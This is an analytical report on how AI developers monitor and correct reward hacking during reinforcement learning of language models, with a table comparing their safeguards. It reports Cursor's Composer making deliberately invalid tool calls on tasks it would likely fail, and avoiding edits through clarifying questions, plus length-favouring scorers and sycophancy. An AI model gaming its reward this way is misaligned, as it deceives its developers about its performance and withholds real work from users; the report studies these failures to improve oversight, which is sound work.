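Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its Composer coding model much more often. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a loop that turns users' reactions to the current checkpoint into rewards and updates the weights. Cursor then releases the new checkpoint if evaluation suites show no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the training data close to the current policy. Jackson and colleagues say this lowers the risk of optimising a behaviour past the point where it helps.

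Cursor reports two exploits. One involved the tool calls Composer sometimes has to make, for example to read a file. Cursor used to discard training examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The second exploit was harder to see. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so the reward could not penalise code it didn't write. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of those questions were useful, but the reward never gave it a reason to stop. The share of responses with edits fell sharply, which Cursor noticed through monitoring, and it changed the reward.

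Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are harder to get away with when the reward comes from real users, because users trying to get work done notice bad results. Their examples only partly support this. In the first, the system had discarded the cases that would have shown the failure, and user reactions can correct a policy only where the reward records them. In the second, a simple count of edits revealed the problem.

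In an experiment with Composer 1.5, users kept 2.3% more of the model's edits in their code and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These measures resemble the reactions Cursor trains on, so they share some of the weakness of OpenAI's user experiment. However, it is harder for a model to get users to keep its code through flattery than to get a thumbs-up that way.

The fast cycle also leaves little time for slow checks. About 33 five-hour cycles fit into one of Meta's seven-day experiments. If a team compares each checkpoint only with the previous one, small losses can accumulate unnoticed. Most evaluations would not detect a loss of 0.2% per checkpoint, but 33 such losses would add up to more than 6%. Also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older one would reveal the decline.

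### Short exposure and length alarms

DeepSeek used its preference reward only briefly. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a final reinforcement learning stage of 1,700 steps. Rules scored answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems throughout. Reward models for helpfulness and safety scored answers to general prompts, but only in the last 400 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

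Their evidence is a chart from a run with the helpfulness reward model. Reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems, declined. Because correct answers to such problems are easy to verify, the benchmark provided a trusted second score without a judge. It can reveal damage to the policy's reasoning, but not whether the general answers that the reward model scored were getting better or worse.

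Over the full final stage, which included the preference reward, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, and the Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029. *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't break these gains down by step, so they don't show whether 400 steps was the best limit. AlpacaEval's judge may also favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model.

DeepSeek had tried a different safeguard a month earlier. Its reward model's preference data included the reasoning behind each reward as well as the reward itself. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that this helps reduce reward hacking on some tasks, but gives no measurement.

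MiniMax, another Chinese developer, relied on monitoring during the run. In *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a generative reward model (a language model used as the scorer) compares each answer to an open-ended prompt with a reference answer and returns −1, 0 or 1. Before training, the developers tested it against human labels. They also had it pick the best of N answers to questions with known answers, and compared how often its pick was correct with how often at least one of the N was correct. For example, if 60% of questions had a correct answer among the candidates and the scorer picked one for only 52%, its errors would account for the 8-point gap.

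The scorer gave longer answers higher scores regardless of the quality of their reasoning. The developers varied the lengths in its training data, added adversarial examples and changed its architecture, but a scorer that had passed its offline tests often still made answers grow longer during training. So they tracked length continuously and recalibrated the scorer as soon as answers grew without a matching gain in task success or depth of reasoning.

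This is the clearest company example of an alarm that leads directly to a repair. *MiniMax-M1* doesn't give the alarm's formula, its threshold or the number of recalibrations, so another team couldn't copy the setup.

### Schedules and signals compared

| Company | What scored the outputs | What checked the scores or the policy | Disclosed timing | What changed after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
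| Meta | Reward model trained on annotators' rankings | Second reward model, LLM-judge metrics, user experiments | New preference data every 25 to 41 days in late 2024; a seven-day experiment per version | Ceiling of 65% on the reward model's win rate |
| OpenAI (GPT-4o) | Several reward signals, including thumbs ratings | Offline evaluations, expert testers, user experiments | Before each release; five major updates in about a year | Rollback, sycophancy tests, power to block a launch |
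| Cursor | Users' reactions to live outputs | Evaluation suites, edit rate, user experiments | As often as every five hours | Corrected reward rules |
| DeepSeek | Rules, plus reward models for general prompts | Programming benchmark | Preference reward in the last 400 of 1,700 steps | Limit on the number of steps |
| MiniMax | Rules, plus a generative reward model | Human-labelled benchmark, length monitoring | Continuous during training | Immediate recalibration |

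The timings measure different things. Meta's and Cursor's intervals are how often new data arrives, DeepSeek's limit is how long a policy trains on one reward, and OpenAI's checks follow its release dates. None of these companies explains its timing by weighing the cost of an audit against the damage from undetected drift.

None of the five publishes an audit rate, an alarm threshold or a false-alarm record for an LLM judge that checks a reward model's scores. Meta's 65% ceiling is the closest to a threshold, but it applies to the reward model's win rate between versions and involves no judge. Netflix's weekly human rating of new texts is the closest to an audit rate, but it checked LLM judges, not a reward model.

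The missing false-alarm records matter most to a team that wants to copy one of these rules. Meta reports one version that exceeded its ceiling and failed, but Meta set the ceiling after seeing that failure. Companies also choose which failures to describe. OpenAI had little choice but to discuss a fault that its users had already noticed, while problems that a routine audit caught before release are less likely to appear in a public post. These cases therefore probably make audits look less effective than they are.
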